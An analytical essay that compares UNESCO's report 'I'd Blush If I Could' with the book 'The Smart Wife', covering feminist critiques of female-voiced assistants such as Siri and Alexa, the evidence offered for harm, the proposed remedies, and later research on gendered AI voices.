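# "The Smart Wife" and UNESCO's "I'd Blush If I Could": feminist critiques of voice assistants

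## The 2019 UNESCO report on female voice assistants

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests aloud. The user says a wake phrase such as "Hey Siri" to a phone or smart speaker, then asks a question or gives a command. The device sends the recording to remote computers, which interpret the request and send back a reply in synthetic speech. People use assistants to check the weather, change the music, lock the door or order goods. By 2019, Apple's Siri, Microsoft's Cortana, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant together held over 90 per cent of the market in many countries.

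In the United States all four launched with a female default voice, meaning the voice a user hears without having chosen one. West, Kraut and Chew (2019), whose report for UNESCO became one of the best-known criticisms of that choice, give these dates:

| Assistant | Release | Male voice option by April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | October 2011 | since June 2013 |
| Cortana | April 2014 | none |
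| Alexa | November 2014 | none |
| Google Assistant | November 2016 | since October 2017 |

They also list all four as female-only at release, which is wrong for Siri. Potter (2011) noted in *Why Are Computer Voices Female?*, published the month Siri launched, that Siri was "a guy" in France and the United Kingdom. Jon Briggs, the original British voice, confirms this for the UK. By 2019 Siri's default voice was female in 17 of its 21 languages and male in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French. Apple gave no public reason for the difference.

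Most of *I'd Blush if I Could* is about the gender gap in digital skills, and only its second "think piece", about fifty pages long, concerns voice assistants. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, prepared the report with German government support for the EQUALS Skills Coalition, an alliance that wants more women and girls to learn digital skills. The opening policy paper reports that women are 25 per cent less likely than men to know how to use digital technology for basic purposes, and four times less likely to know how to programme. The first think piece examines why countries with more gender equality have fewer women taking advanced computing degrees. In the second, West and colleagues treat assistants as an example of what happens when few women help to build a technology, whereas Strengers and Kennedy's book starts from the home and the work expected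 of wives.

### The title and the Quartz test

"I'd Blush If I Could" is named after a reply Siri used to give to the insult "You're a bitch". Much of the report's evidence on such replies comes from Leah Fessler, a journalist who tested the four assistants for the news site Quartz in February 2017. Fessler addressed sexual insults, comments and demands to each one, repeated them to see whether the replies became firmer, and sorted the results using the Linguistic Society of America's definition of sexual harassment. The assistants most often gave evasive replies, sometimes thanked her or flirted, and rarely objected.

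Alexa answered "You're a bitch" with "Well, thanks for the feedback" and "You're pretty" with "That's really nice, thanks!" Google's device responded to "You're a bitch" by apologizing for not understanding. Cortana came closest to refusing when it answered a request for sex with "Nope". Siri did say "Stop", but only after Fessler said things like "You're hot" eight times in a row. As a check, Fessler also repeated harmless sentences, such as "You are a giraffe", and Siri never told Fessler to stop. Fessler concluded that Apple's programmers had foreseen the harassment and had set a very high threshold for objecting to it. The technology was capable of a firm answer, since Google's device, which otherwise understood little, stated plainly that rape is never okay.

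This evidence came from one journalist testing a sample of phrases, but the broad pattern has some scholarly support. In *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser collected replies to harassment from a range of conversational systems and found that the commercial ones mainly avoided answering. West and colleagues also attribute to Quartz a finding that Siri responded more provocatively to sexual requests from men than to the same requests from women. This claim looks weaker, because it would need a comparison between male and female users, and Fessler's account of the method mentions none.

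The companies had already begun to rewrite the replies. Amazon told Fessler that it had given Alexa a "disengagement mode" in the spring of 2017 in response to customer feedback, according to a follow-up quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple under fire for Siri's responses to sexual harassment* (2017). Late that year, about 17,000 people signed a petition on the social network Care2 asking for assistants that push back. West and colleagues repeat the view that the petition and the Quartz test together helped prompt Apple and Amazon to act, but the petition came too late to explain the change Amazon made in the spring. By April 2019, Siri answered the old insult with "I don't know how to respond to that", and Alexa answered some sexual questions with "I'm not going to respond to that".

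West and colleagues consider this an improvement, but an insufficient one, because the assistants still rarely label abuse as inappropriate. They also quote Ian Bogost, a more radical critic, who called Alexa "a countertop housemaid" in *The Atlantic* in 2018. Bogost argues that the sexism lies in making software a woman and then a servant, and that changing the script cannot remove it.

### The argument

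The companies defended female voices as a response to customers' taste. Amazon told *Business Insider* that women's voices came across as more sympathetic and pleasant in its research. Microsoft said in 2017 that a female voice was "the stronger choice" for a helpful and trustworthy assistant (Blakemore, 2024, *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*). On this account, companies use female voices because pleasing customers makes money, not because of bias. Fessler largely accepted that customers prefer female voices, but blamed the preference on centuries of inequality. West and colleagues doubt that a general preference for female voices exists.

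West and colleagues offer evidence of mixed quality against the claim that people prefer female voices. They cite research suggesting that most people prefer low-pitched masculine speech, that listeners like a male voice for authoritative statements and a female one for help, and that people tend to prefer the voice of the opposite sex. But the source for the claim about masculine speech is a study of the voices people want in leaders, which is weak evidence about the voices they want for tasks like setting a kitchen timer. West and colleagues also read many accounts of women switching from a female voice to a male one and none of a man doing so, but these are anecdotes. Blakemore cites a 2020 survey in which most men and most women said they wanted a female voice on their smart speaker, so the preference is probably real for this product.

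The point about where the preference for female voices comes from still holds. Clifford Nass, a Stanford communications scholar who studied how people respond to talking machines, found that most listeners hear female voices as cooperative and helpful and male ones as authoritative. Speaking to Potter about Siri, Nass said that a male voice is "seen as a better teacher of technology" and described Apple's choice as a matter of "expertise versus caring". Jessi Hempel of *Wired* said that people want help from their devices but also want to be the boss of them. If that is right, customers like a female voice *as an assistant's voice*, and a company that follows their taste builds the stereotype into the product. As examples of machines with other jobs, West and colleagues cite IBM's Watson, which had a male voice when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, and Japanese brokerages, which used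 an automated female voice to quote share prices and a male one to confirm the trade.

Companies have also sometimes assumed the preference before measuring it. The MIT Press Reader's *Bitching Betty Speaks* describes earlier talking machines, such as supermarket scanners, whose makers accepted the extra cost of storing a higher-pitched voice on a chip. They cited market research, most of which consisted of assumptions about gender roles gathered from interviews with professional men.

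West and colleagues link the assistants' design to the shortage of women in technical jobs at the companies that built them. In 2017 women held 23 per cent of these jobs at Apple, 20 per cent at Google and 17.5 per cent at Microsoft. They call it "perhaps unsurprising" that such teams produced subservient feminine characters with jokes aimed at men. They think flirtatious replies to harassment and a female default on most assistants would have been unlikely if more women had held technical and senior posts.

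*I'd Blush If I Could* links a balanced workforce to fairer products but concedes that the threads between them are "far from straight". The publicity was less careful. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* asked why assistants have female names and submissive personalities, and said the answer was that hardly any women work in the technical teams. UNESCO's report does not compare assistants built by mixed teams with those built by mostly male ones. It does mention a banking chatbot called Kai, whose mostly female creators avoided giving it a gender, but one case cannot show whether a team's gender balance affects its product, particularly as Kai communicates only in text.

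The report then turns to the harms of female voice assistants. Safiya Noble, a sociologist at the University of Southern California, describes the orders people give to assistants ("find x", "call x") as "powerful socialization tools", which teach children in particular that women and girls respond on demand. Calvin Lai, a Harvard researcher on unconscious bias, says that how people associate a group with a role depends on how often they meet the two together. Each order to a female voice adds one more pairing of "woman" with "assistant", and over a billion people knew these voices by 2019. Lai adds that the more a culture equates women with assistants, the more people will see real women that way, and penalise those who do not behave like assistants.

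West and colleagues argue that mild replies to abuse add to the damage. In their view, when an assistant with a woman's voice thanks the user for an insult or dodges it, the exchange suggests that harassment meets no resistance and has no consequences. Following Fessler, they also argue that indirect answers teach a poor lesson about consent.

The report offers less support for its other worries. Users may hear an assistant's stupid mistakes as a woman's mistakes. Reading out one short answer may also suggest that women deal in simple facts and refer hard questions elsewhere, though West and colleagues call this effect "unclear". They also expect assistants that simulate emotion to present women as endlessly patient, with no needs of their own.

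"I'd Blush If I Could" does not accuse the designers of malice. It calls sexist dialogue "probably less a symptom of prejudice than of oversight", which is generous given the report's own evidence. Oversight may explain why nobody thought hard about a particular joke, but it does not explain why assistants were female by default. The report calls the decision to give them a gender "almost certainly intentional" and describes the writers whom companies hired to invent the characters. Google's team imagined its assistant as a young woman from Colorado who enjoys kayaking. Deborah Harrison, who wrote for Cortana, said in 2016 that the team had tried to keep the character from being subservient in a way that would perpetuate old expectations of women, so at least one company had seen the problem.

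### The evidence for harm

The central claim, that feminised assistants change how people treat women, is an inference. West and colleagues present no experiment that measures people's attitudes or conduct toward women before and after using an assistant. They apply a general account of how exposure builds associations to a new kind of exposure. For the inference to hold, listeners must mentally register a synthetic voice as an instance of a woman, the added exposure must matter against everything else they see of women's work, and the stronger association must affect their behaviour. Any of these could be true, but none follows from the devices' popularity. When West and colleagues write, straight after Lai's remarks, that "this demonstrates" technology can widen inequality, they claim more than their evidence supports.

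"I'd Blush If I Could" recommends research into how far the gendering of assistants influences the behaviour of men and women, with special attention to children, which implies that the effect was not yet established. Yet Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director for gender equality, stated as fact in the announcement that the assistants' "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices". In 2019 this was a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, and researchers have since run experiments on users.

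The report cites a March 2018 survey in which the software company LivePerson asked 1,000 Americans whether they could name a woman leader in technology. Of the 8.3 per cent who said they could, only half gave a name when asked, and a quarter of those names were Siri or Alexa. About ten people, or 1 per cent of everyone asked, therefore named an assistant. West and colleagues admit that the sample was small, but still conclude that "segments of the population" mistake assistants for living women in technology. About ten answers, some of which may have been jokes, are weak evidence for that conclusion.

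The survey's sponsor, LivePerson, was not neutral either. Two months later, its chief executive campaigned publicly against feminised assistants in *Thousands of Sexist AI Bots Could Be Coming* (LoCascio, 2018). The survey's less striking results are more useful. According to Scripps News' *Americans Suck At Naming Female Tech Leaders, Survey Finds*, about half the respondents could identify a famous male technology leader, but only 4 per cent could name a woman. The survey also found that 85 per cent knew the default voices were usually female, while 53 per cent had never thought about why.

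The sourcing of a well-known anecdote is also untidy. West and colleagues write that BMW recalled a car in Germany in the late 1990s because so many drivers complained about taking directions from a female navigation voice. Their footnote leads to a 2011 CNN article. The next footnote, which should support the claim about Japanese brokerages, leads instead to a page about the BMW recall on a website called "Hoax or Fact". Potter, who takes the story from Nass, mentions the complaints but no recall, and West and colleagues cite no BMW document. The complaints are better supported than the recall. This matters little, since the anecdote only illustrates the link between male voices and authority.

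### The recommendations

The report ends with eighteen recommendations. The first five are about gathering evidence: studying the bias that assistants express and how it affects users, collecting data on where and for what purposes people use male and female assistants, tracking the makeup of the teams that build them, and monitoring emerging technologies. Numbers 6 to 11 concern the products themselves. Four of these are set out below, and the other two are to create public collections of gender-sensitive code and to improve training data. Numbers 12 to 15 concern the report's main subject and cover teaching girls digital skills, hiring and promoting women, changing workplace culture, and using gender analysis in research and development. In the last three, the report urges governments to put pressure on companies by using their purchasing power to demand gender balance in voices and teams,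 making it easier for users to switch assistants, and setting up public oversight.

Four of the product recommendations bear directly on the criticism:

- **Defaults (6).** "End the practice of making digital assistants female by default." The software should ask users to choose a voice during setup, with male and female options at a minimum and no stereotyped labels such as "cheerful" or "assertive".
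- **Machine gender (7).** Explore the feasibility of a "machine gender" that is "neither obviously male nor female", and test whether consumers want technology that is clearly non-human and does not try to mimic people.
- **Replies to abuse (10).** "Programme digital assistants to discourage gender-based insults and other overtly abusive language." Requests for sexual favours should meet a flat "no" or "that is not appropriate".
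- **Disclosure (11).** Require operators to announce an assistant as non-human at the start of an interaction. The model is a Californian law against using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity.

If most customers do prefer a female voice for this kind of help, as the companies say, many will choose one at setup even without a female default, and the pairing of "woman" with "assistant" will continue much as before. The user would then make the choice instead of the company, which matters for responsibility but less for Lai's mechanism. A machine gender would break the pairing, provided listeners did not still hear a man or a woman. West and colleagues saw some promise in Q, a gender-ambiguous voice released that March, but they admit that nobody knew whether consumers would want one.

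The recommendation on abuse is the most modest and the easiest to carry out, because it needs only new lines in a script. Fessler had wanted to go further, with replies that identify the harassment and link to guidance on consent. The case for disclosure began with Duplex, a Google system that telephoned restaurants and hair salons in 2018 with voices so natural that staff did not realise they were talking to a machine. West and colleagues fear that people fooled by a female-sounding machine may come to trust real women less. They give no evidence for this, but the case for disclosure hardly depends on it, because people have good reason to want to know whether a caller is human.

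Apple and Google declined to comment when the report came out, and Amazon did not immediately respond, according to a press story that ISPR reposted as *Virtual assistants reinforce gender bias, UN finds* (2019).

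## The argument of "The Smart Wife" and how it differs from UNESCO's

Strengers and Kennedy's *The Smart Wife* came out in September 2020, sixteen months after the UNESCO report. Yolande Strengers was an associate professor of digital technology and society at Monash University, and Jenny Kennedy was a postdoctoral research fellow at RMIT University, both in Melbourne. According to Linda Paxling's review in the journal *Tecnoscienza*, the book draws on interviews, observation and home tours in Australian households, interviews with people in the Australian industry, and an analysis of press articles, trade articles and promotional videos from several countries.

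According to Monash Lens' *Help or hindrance?*, Strengers studied households three or four years before the book appeared, when Alexa and Google Home were new, looking at the devices' usefulness and environmental impact. Fieldwork of this kind can show who sets up a device, who fixes it and how a family talks about it, but not whether owning one changes how people treat women. Households that bought smart devices so early were also hardly typical.

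### The missing wife

"The Smart Wife" defines a smart wife as any robot, connected device or piece of software that takes on work traditionally expected of wives. It calls this work "wifework", which covers housework, care, emotional support and sexual service. Kennedy told Digital Trends (*It's time to give Siri, Alexa, and other smart home devices a feminist reboot*) that the term applies to any technology "designed to perform any kind of wifely role in the home". A robot vacuum cleaner therefore counts because it does housework, even if it never speaks.

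The argument of *The Smart Wife* starts with a shortage of domestic labour. As more women take paid jobs, fewer are available to run a home, which Strengers and Kennedy call a "wife drought". Rottenberg (2020), in a review for *Times Higher Education*, notes that they also point to falling marriage rates and women's growing reluctance to define themselves through men. Women still do about 75 per cent of the world's unpaid care and domestic labour, according to a figure from the book that the historian of technology Rachel Maines quotes in a 2023 review. Companies offer feminised devices to make up for the shortage.

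Strengers and Kennedy argue that these devices mainly imitate the American housewife of the 1950s, who was white, middle-class, married to a man and devoted to the home. Strengers told Monash Lens that the problem is that assistants present one type of woman "en masse around the world", not necessarily that they are female. She and Kennedy also recognise other models. *Male-Order Brides* (Strengers and Kennedy, 2020), an extract adapted for Slate, describes Azuma Hikari, a Japanese assistant that appears as a hologram of a 20-year-old woman in a glass tube. Its makers call it a "bride character". It greets its "master" at the door, sends him messages such as "come home early" and turns off the lights when he leaves.

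The last step in the argument concerns what companies gain. In DW's *Do Siri and Alexa need a feminist reboot?* (2020), Strengers called the feminine persona "a deliberate strategy" to help people like these devices and welcome them into their homes. The devices also collect data and sell things, and in *Smart wife in crisis*, written early in the coronavirus pandemic, Strengers argues that "feminine likability and friendly servitude" hide those purposes. Kennedy told DW that people ask whether they trust the device when they should be asking whether they trust "the corporation behind the woman".

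The labour shortage explains robot vacuum cleaners and care robots better than it explains voice assistants. Alexa can add milk to a shopping list, but Strengers and Kennedy concede, as Maines notes, that no household device of the time could cook a full meal or change a nappy. If the shortage were driving demand, the women who do most domestic labour might be expected to lead the buying. Strengers and Kennedy report instead that men are more likely than women to buy smart home devices, although young American women are keen on them too. Maines suggests that the men are looking for a wife. The claim about companies' motives is stronger, because it does not depend on the shortage and agrees with Amazon's and Microsoft's defence of female voices.

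### Rosie, Pepper, Alexa and Harmony

Strengers and Kennedy build four chapters around four machines. One is Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, a 1960s American cartoon about a family in the future. Many people name their robot vacuum cleaners Rosie, and the character helped to inspire the Roomba, a popular model. Strengers and Kennedy argue that people who want a Rosie want housework done silently and out of sight, and consider it simple enough for a machine. In a passage quoted by Digital Trends, they say this implies that housework is "mundane, easy, and valueless".

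"The Smart Wife" treats Pepper, a humanoid robot designed for social contact, as a smart wife even though it has no clear gender. Paxling explains that some roboticists model such robots on children because people are frightened by robots that seem too human. Strengers objects to the industry's reliance on big eyes and soothing voices, which in her view reinforces expectations of how women should look and behave. Strengers and Kennedy also cite the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who sees a push in Japan to use social and care robots to free up women's time for having children. If Robertson is right, a robot of ambiguous gender can still support a very traditional view of women's role.

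The chapter on Alexa turns to the environment. In *Voice assistants*, an extract from that chapter, Kennedy and Strengers call the smart wife "an ecofeminist nightmare". Ecofeminists connect the exploitation of nature with the exploitation of women. Kennedy and Strengers draw on *Anatomy of an AI System*, a 2018 study in which Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler traced an Amazon Echo speaker from the mining of its materials to the dump. Kennedy and Strengers argue that Alexa's soothing voice keeps users from thinking about the mines, the toxic waste and the insecure workers, most of them in poorer countries. They also compare Alexa to the Borg, a race in *Star Trek* that absorbs other species into a collective mind, and cast the heads of Silicon Valley companies as its kings.

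The supply chain is real, but it is harder to show that the voice helps hide it, since buyers of laptops that don't speak rarely think about lithium mines either. Monash Lens attributes 0.3 per cent of global carbon emissions in 2018 to data centres and over 2 per cent to all information technology, but these totals include phone networks and televisions, so they similarly don't isolate the effect of smart speakers.

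Harmony is a sex robot made by the American company RealDoll. Buyers can choose among 18 personality traits, including "shy", "jealous" and "insecure", and the robot remembers its owner's favourite food. Strengers and Kennedy object that Harmony embodies a pornographic idea of women which sometimes celebrates sex without consent, though they say they do not mean to condemn anyone's sexual tastes. Strengers links Harmony to Siri and Alexa because they have similar voice software and servile personalities. She told Monash Lens that most buyers want conversation and companionship that they have not found with women, which makes Harmony seem like an extreme case of what the assistants offer.

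### Extra work and jokes about faults

Smart devices also make work. Someone has to clear the floor before the robot vacuum cleaner starts, untangle its wheels and reconnect it to the wi-fi. Strengers and Kennedy connect this with the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's observation that household technology often creates "more work for mother" by raising standards and adding tasks. In a talk summarised by the Institute for Gender and the Economy, Kennedy said that a smart wife brings the assumption that "you should be more organized" and get more done in a day.

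Researchers call setting up and maintaining such devices "digital housekeeping". In the homes that Strengers and Kennedy studied, mostly men did this work, often because they enjoyed the technology. Households tend not to count it as housework, but a man who spends the evening repairing the lighting system has less time for chores such as laundry, which may then fall to his partner. This is one of the book's better-supported points, since it comes from watching and interviewing the people concerned. To learn whether women end up with more housework overall, researchers would need records of how couples spent their time before and after they got the devices.

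The chapter "Bitches with Glitches" is about who gets blamed when a device fails. During Strengers's interviews, an assistant would sometimes answer a question meant for the householder, who then apologised and called it "glitchy" or said it was not as clever as they had hoped. In an example from Digital Trends, users discovered that asking Siri for a second definition of "mother" produced a swear word, and reporters wrote that Siri had "a bad mouth", as though the fault lay with a badly behaved woman rather than Apple. Strengers and Kennedy argue that such jokes reinforce the stereotype that women are less intelligent. The jokes also shift blame away from the manufacturer, and that effect is easier to see than any change in what the joker thinks of women.

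### The "manifesta"

The book ends with a nine-part "manifesta", a feminist manifesto for "rebooting" the smart wife. Its best-known proposal is queering, which means designing devices that unsettle fixed ideas of male and female instead of removing gender. Thred quotes Strengers as saying that removing gender "oversimplifies" the matter, because devices are gendered by what they say, their personalities, form and purpose as well as by voice. Her co-author Kennedy told DW that male and genderless voices do not address one of the main problems, which is the kind of work the devices do and how little people value it. Strengers told Digital Trends that the devices' "fundamental personalities" have to change too.

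It is less clear what a queered assistant would sound like. Strengers says there are other ways to make a machine likeable and that the alternative to a sweet-natured assistant need not be rude or violent. Digital Trends cites the banking chatbot Kai, which West and colleagues also praised, as a bot that has a personality but deflects sexual suggestions and questions about its gender. That is arguably closer to UNESCO's idea of avoiding gender than to queering.

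Strengers and Kennedy also want more women in the industry that makes the devices, and Strengers would bring in anthropologists and sociologists too. They want clear ethical guidelines, and Kennedy described a verification scheme that would let buyers see how a company designed a device and whether it works for everyone in a household or mainly for a white man. They ask journalists to blame companies for the devices' faults, and film-makers to imagine different machines, since designers often cite science fiction as an inspiration.

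The manifesta also calls for affirmative consent, the principle that a partner must clearly agree and that silence is not enough. Paxling writes that Strengers and Kennedy think sex robots could have advantages if designers built this principle in. Users might get into the habit of asking, though they may learn little about consent from a machine programmed to agree. Finally, Strengers and Kennedy want society to value femininity more highly in all its forms, which no manufacturer can bring about by redesigning a product. This demand follows from their view that a device doing care and domestic work would seem less lowly if such work had more prestige.

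### The book and the UNESCO report compared

Strengers and Kennedy quote the UNESCO report, including its description of the early Siri as "a sassy young woman". The two works therefore share some evidence as well as some opinions, and their agreement should not count as two independent findings.

| Point | UNESCO report | *The Smart Wife* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Voice assistants, within a report on digital skills | All devices that do wifework, from vacuum cleaners to sex robots |
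| Servile female personas | Teach people that women respond on demand | Revive the 1950s housewife |
| Weak replies to abuse | Suggest that harassment has no consequences | Help to make abuse of women seem normal |
| Main cause | Too few women in technical teams | Commercial strategy in a male-dominated industry |
| Customers' preference for female voices | Doubtful as a general rule | Real, and shaped by stereotypes |
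| Remedy for the persona | Let users choose a voice; explore a machine gender | Queer the whole device |
| Data and the environment | Not a main subject | Central to the argument |

"The Smart Wife" and "I'd Blush If I Could" are closest on the makeup of the industry. Strengers and Kennedy report that men made up 85 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 90 per cent at Google, and that women's share of American computer science degrees fell from 37 per cent in the early 1980s to 18 per cent in 2016. UN News gives women's share of AI researchers as 12 per cent. But the two works explain the female voice differently, and the explanations have different implications for hiring. If feminine personas are an oversight, as West and colleagues suggest the sexist dialogue is, then women on the team may notice what men missed. If companies use them because they sell, a woman in charge of the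 product faces the same commercial pressure as a man. Strengers and Kennedy hold the second view, yet "who gets to code" is still one of their main proposals. Kennedy defends it by arguing that more women would change whom designers imagine as the user. This could well improve the jokes and the features, but it is less likely to make a company give up a profitable persona.

They also differ on whether people generally prefer female voices. West and colleagues doubted it, whereas Strengers and Kennedy accept that most people do, at least for directions, housework and talk about relationships. The book's position fits the survey evidence on smart speakers better and weakens the case for UNESCO's voice menu.

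The dispute over remedies is partly about different harms. West and colleagues are most concerned about pairing a woman's voice with orders, so changing the voice could reduce the harm even if people valued housework no more than before. Kennedy worries that society undervalues wifework and the people who do it, which a male Alexa would not change. Strengers's objection also applies more strongly to a gender-ambiguous voice than to UNESCO's full idea of a machine gender, which covers personality too. Pepper shows why the full idea would still not satisfy her, since it would leave the robot's form and purpose in place. UNESCO's proposal has the practical advantage of being easier to check, because anyone can see whether a phone asks its owner to choose a voice, while designers might never agree on whether a device is queer enough.

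### Reviews and replies

Reviewers were divided over the book. Paxling found it thought-provoking and enjoyable. Rottenberg called its criticism "trenchant – if somewhat predictable", since it is unsurprising that companies feminise machines built for work that women have always done. But Rottenberg still thought the book was important for showing how new technology continues the old contempt for domestic labour.

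Maines was much more critical, and objected above all that the book speculates about what might happen but offers little on how to measure what has happened. "The Smart Wife" says that depictions of smart wives affect how people treat devices and, in turn, how they treat women. Maines argues that showing this would require reliable data on how people behaved before the devices arrived. People also swore at machines long before the machines could answer. Maines's father-in-law, a millwright, was certain that machinery worked better when cursed. Maines also asks why the book never compares domestic robots with the industrial robots that build cars, and whether swearing at those puts human car workers at risk.

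The demand for data is fair, and it applies equally to UNESCO. The father-in-law example is a weaker argument, because it shows that people abuse machines without any feminine persona, whereas "The Smart Wife" makes a claim about what the persona adds. Kennedy told Digital Trends that the concern was never "protecting robot feelings" but that abuse of a feminised object can help to normalise abuse. Her claim about sex robots was more cautious, which makes it easier to believe but much harder to test. She said that critics do not necessarily expect owners to mistreat women, only that the robots feed a culture.

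Maines accepts that solid evidence supports other dangers described in the book, such as stalking, hacking and invasions of privacy, but does not see how a feminist reboot would reduce them. This objection is serious because an assistant with an unconventional personality could record just as much as the present Alexa. The book's ethical guidelines might limit what an assistant collects, but a privacy campaigner with no interest in gender could propose the same rules.

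Paxling points out that more technology for more people is incompatible with an ecofeminist view of the planet, a problem Strengers and Kennedy also raise in "The Smart Wife". In their chapter on Alexa, they consider concluding that the smart wife is "a waste of everyone's time", and they doubt that it saves energy once its effects outside the home are included. Yet they call abandoning it "unrealistic", because most people live under capitalism and connected devices are now part of that system. They reject smart wives "as a universally good idea" but ask for better ones while the devices continue to spread.

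"The Smart Wife" does not tell people to throw their devices out. According to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, the book argues that assistants are already built into phones, televisions and speakers, that many people find them useful, and that the pressure should fall on companies and regulators instead of consumers. This is a reasonable view of who has the power to change things, but an assistant that feminists could happily recommend would probably sell more units, which conflicts with the book's environmental concerns. Its most promising answer is its environmental proposals, which include scrutiny of the whole supply chain and support for "right to repair" laws that make devices last longer and easier to repair.

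## Other feminist scholarship and later research on gendered AI

### Wife or servant

Heather Suzanne Woods, a scholar of rhetoric, made part of Strengers and Kennedy's argument two years before their book. In *Asking More of Siri and Alexa* (2018), she argues that the assistants take on the manner of a caretaker, mother or wife, which she calls "digital domesticity", and that this familiar character eases people's worries about devices that collect their data. She treats the wife as only one of several domestic roles, and her main subject is surveillance, not housework. Woods interprets the personas but does not test whether people trust a female voice with more data than a male one, and neither do Strengers and Kennedy.

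Thao Phan's *Amazon Echo and the Aesthetics of Whiteness* (2019) adds race and class to the critique. Phan argues that Alexa sounds like an educated, white, native speaker of English, yet Black and immigrant women did much of the paid domestic work in the United States that the device evokes. In Phan's view, Amazon offers customers an idealised relationship between master and servant with its history removed. Strengers and Kennedy also say that the smart wife's model is white and middle-class, but Phan focuses on the domestic workers such women employed.

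Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora depart furthest from the "wife" account. In *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), they argue that people imagine robots and software as replacements for enslaved, colonised and badly paid workers, whose labour allowed others to think of themselves as free. This fantasy also hides the people still working, such as those who do small online tasks that customers believe are automated. On this view, a device's gender matters less than the wish for a servant who never objects. The epilogue's title includes the phrase "Why There Is No Such Thing as a Feminist AI", a claim that is hard to reconcile with a feminist reboot.

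For voice assistants, "servant" seems the better word. People summon Alexa by name, give an order and owe nothing in return. The word also covers the male British Siri, since a butler is a servant too. Rosie is the Jetsons' maid, in a household that already has a wife. "Wife" fits better where a product offers affection or sex along with the chores, as Azuma Hikari and Harmony do. Unlike "servant", it also conveys that the housework is unpaid, which is why people often fail to count it as work.

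Whether critics call the assistant a wife or a servant affects the remedy. A queered assistant might stop resembling a 1950s housewife and still obey every order, which would satisfy a critic of the wife persona but not a critic of servitude. The servant account has its own difficulty, because software does not suffer from taking orders. The objection must therefore be either that the fantasy of having a servant shapes how people treat human workers or that it hides those workers from view. The second claim is easier to support, because the hidden workers exist whether or not anyone's attitudes change.

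### The term "smart wife" after 2020

Few researchers seem to have developed the concept of the smart wife, and its inventors did much of that work themselves. In *More Work for Big Mother* (2021), Jathan Sadowski, Strengers and Kennedy use the name "Big Mother" for a smart home that monitors and manages a household, and makes money from it, under the guise of maternal care. A mother is a better metaphor for a system that watches its owner than a wife who takes orders. Strengers and four other colleagues took up the manifesta's demand for affirmative consent in *What Can HCI Learn from Sexual Consent?* (2021), which adapts practices such as safewords and continuing dialogue to human–computer interaction (HCI) in general.

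Companion chatbots seem an obvious next case for the critique in "The Smart Wife", because they offer the emotional support that the book counts as wifework. In *Ideal Technologies, Ideal Women* (2023), Iliana Depounti, Paula Saukko and Simone Natale examined how Reddit users discussed their "girlfriends" on the app Replika. They found that ideas about the perfect technology blended with ideas about the perfect woman. Their subject is close to Strengers and Kennedy's, but their main concept is the "imaginary", a shared picture of what a technology is or could become. Many other papers cite "The Smart Wife" only in passing, for the general point that companies feminise assistants.

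In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) study voices that the speech company ElevenLabs offers under labels such as "flirty" and "temptress". They cite the UNESCO report but not Strengers and Kennedy, and they never use the term "smart wife", describing the early assistants instead as a stereotypical "secretary". They also point out that Alexa's voice was a means of doing tasks such as setting alarms, whereas ElevenLabs sells the voice itself.

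Ross and colleagues played 30 recordings of ten voices to 120 people in the United States and Canada, who chose three adjectives for each from a list of 36. Listeners more often chose submissive and sexual words for the female voices, and dominant and positive words for the male ones. To separate the voice from the script, the researchers had the six sexualised voices read both flirtatious lines and a neutral passage:

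| Text read by the sexualised voices | Sexual adjectives, female voices | Sexual adjectives, male voices |
|---|---|---|
| Flirtatious lines | 57% | 46% |
| Neutral passage | 36% | 18% |

How sexual the male voices sounded therefore depended more on the script. The female voices still sounded sexual when they read something harmless, perhaps because of their breathiness and sighs. The prompts for all three female voices include the word "breathy". This supports Strengers's point that changing a device's lines is not enough. But not everyone found the voices seductive, and one listener called a recording "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy". Three voices of each gender are also a small sample of one company's catalogue, and the experiment measured what listeners heard, not what they did afterwards.

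### How people describe and judge assistants

The UNESCO report and "The Smart Wife" assume that users think of assistants as female. In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) tested this by collecting 39,123 English-language reviews and forum posts and using software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant. "She" and "her" made up 81 per cent of the pronouns for Siri and between 70 and 77 per cent of those for Alexa, depending on the website. For Google Assistant, the figure was 37 per cent in app reviews and 11 per cent on Reddit, and the most common pronoun was "it". These figures are shares of pronouns, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of users. They also date from 2021, before today's much more fluent assistants.

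Abercrombie and colleagues put the same 100 questions to each assistant, and two annotators judged whether the answers sounded human. Google Assistant's did 47 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for Alexa's and 12 per cent for Siri's, yet users were least likely to call Google Assistant "she". Google had given it a default female voice but no human name, so the name may matter more than the dialogue in making people think of an assistant as a woman. This is only a reasonable guess, because the comparison covers just three products, which differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that UNESCO's recommendations on voices left out something important, since most writers called Siri "she" even though it offered a male voice.

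Whether people judge a female assistant differently is less clear. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) had 40 people shop online using a mock smart speaker that made mistakes. The speaker had a feminine, masculine or ambiguous voice and responded to mistakes with either an apology or compensation. Apologies made it seem warmer, and compensation made it seem more competent. Men preferred an apologetic feminine assistant to an apologetic masculine one and reacted to it more sociably. This fits the concern that some men prefer a machine that sounds like a deferential woman.

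Men also interrupted the speaker more often than women did, regardless of its voice. If the feminine voice led to more rudeness, they should have interrupted it most often. However, an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a modest difference. Mahmood and Huang also describe conflicting earlier findings. In one study, people trusted a feminine voice more at home and a masculine one more in an office, while in another, people showed no gender bias when they used Siri for calculations, information and jokes.

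The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Videira and DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*, asked people to rate assistants that appeared male or female and did stereotypically masculine or feminine work. They found no overall preference for the female assistants, which supports West and colleagues' doubts that people generally prefer them. People rated assistants they saw as very feminine the most credible of all in feminine tasks and the least credible in masculine ones. The type of task made no difference to the credibility of assistants they saw as masculine.

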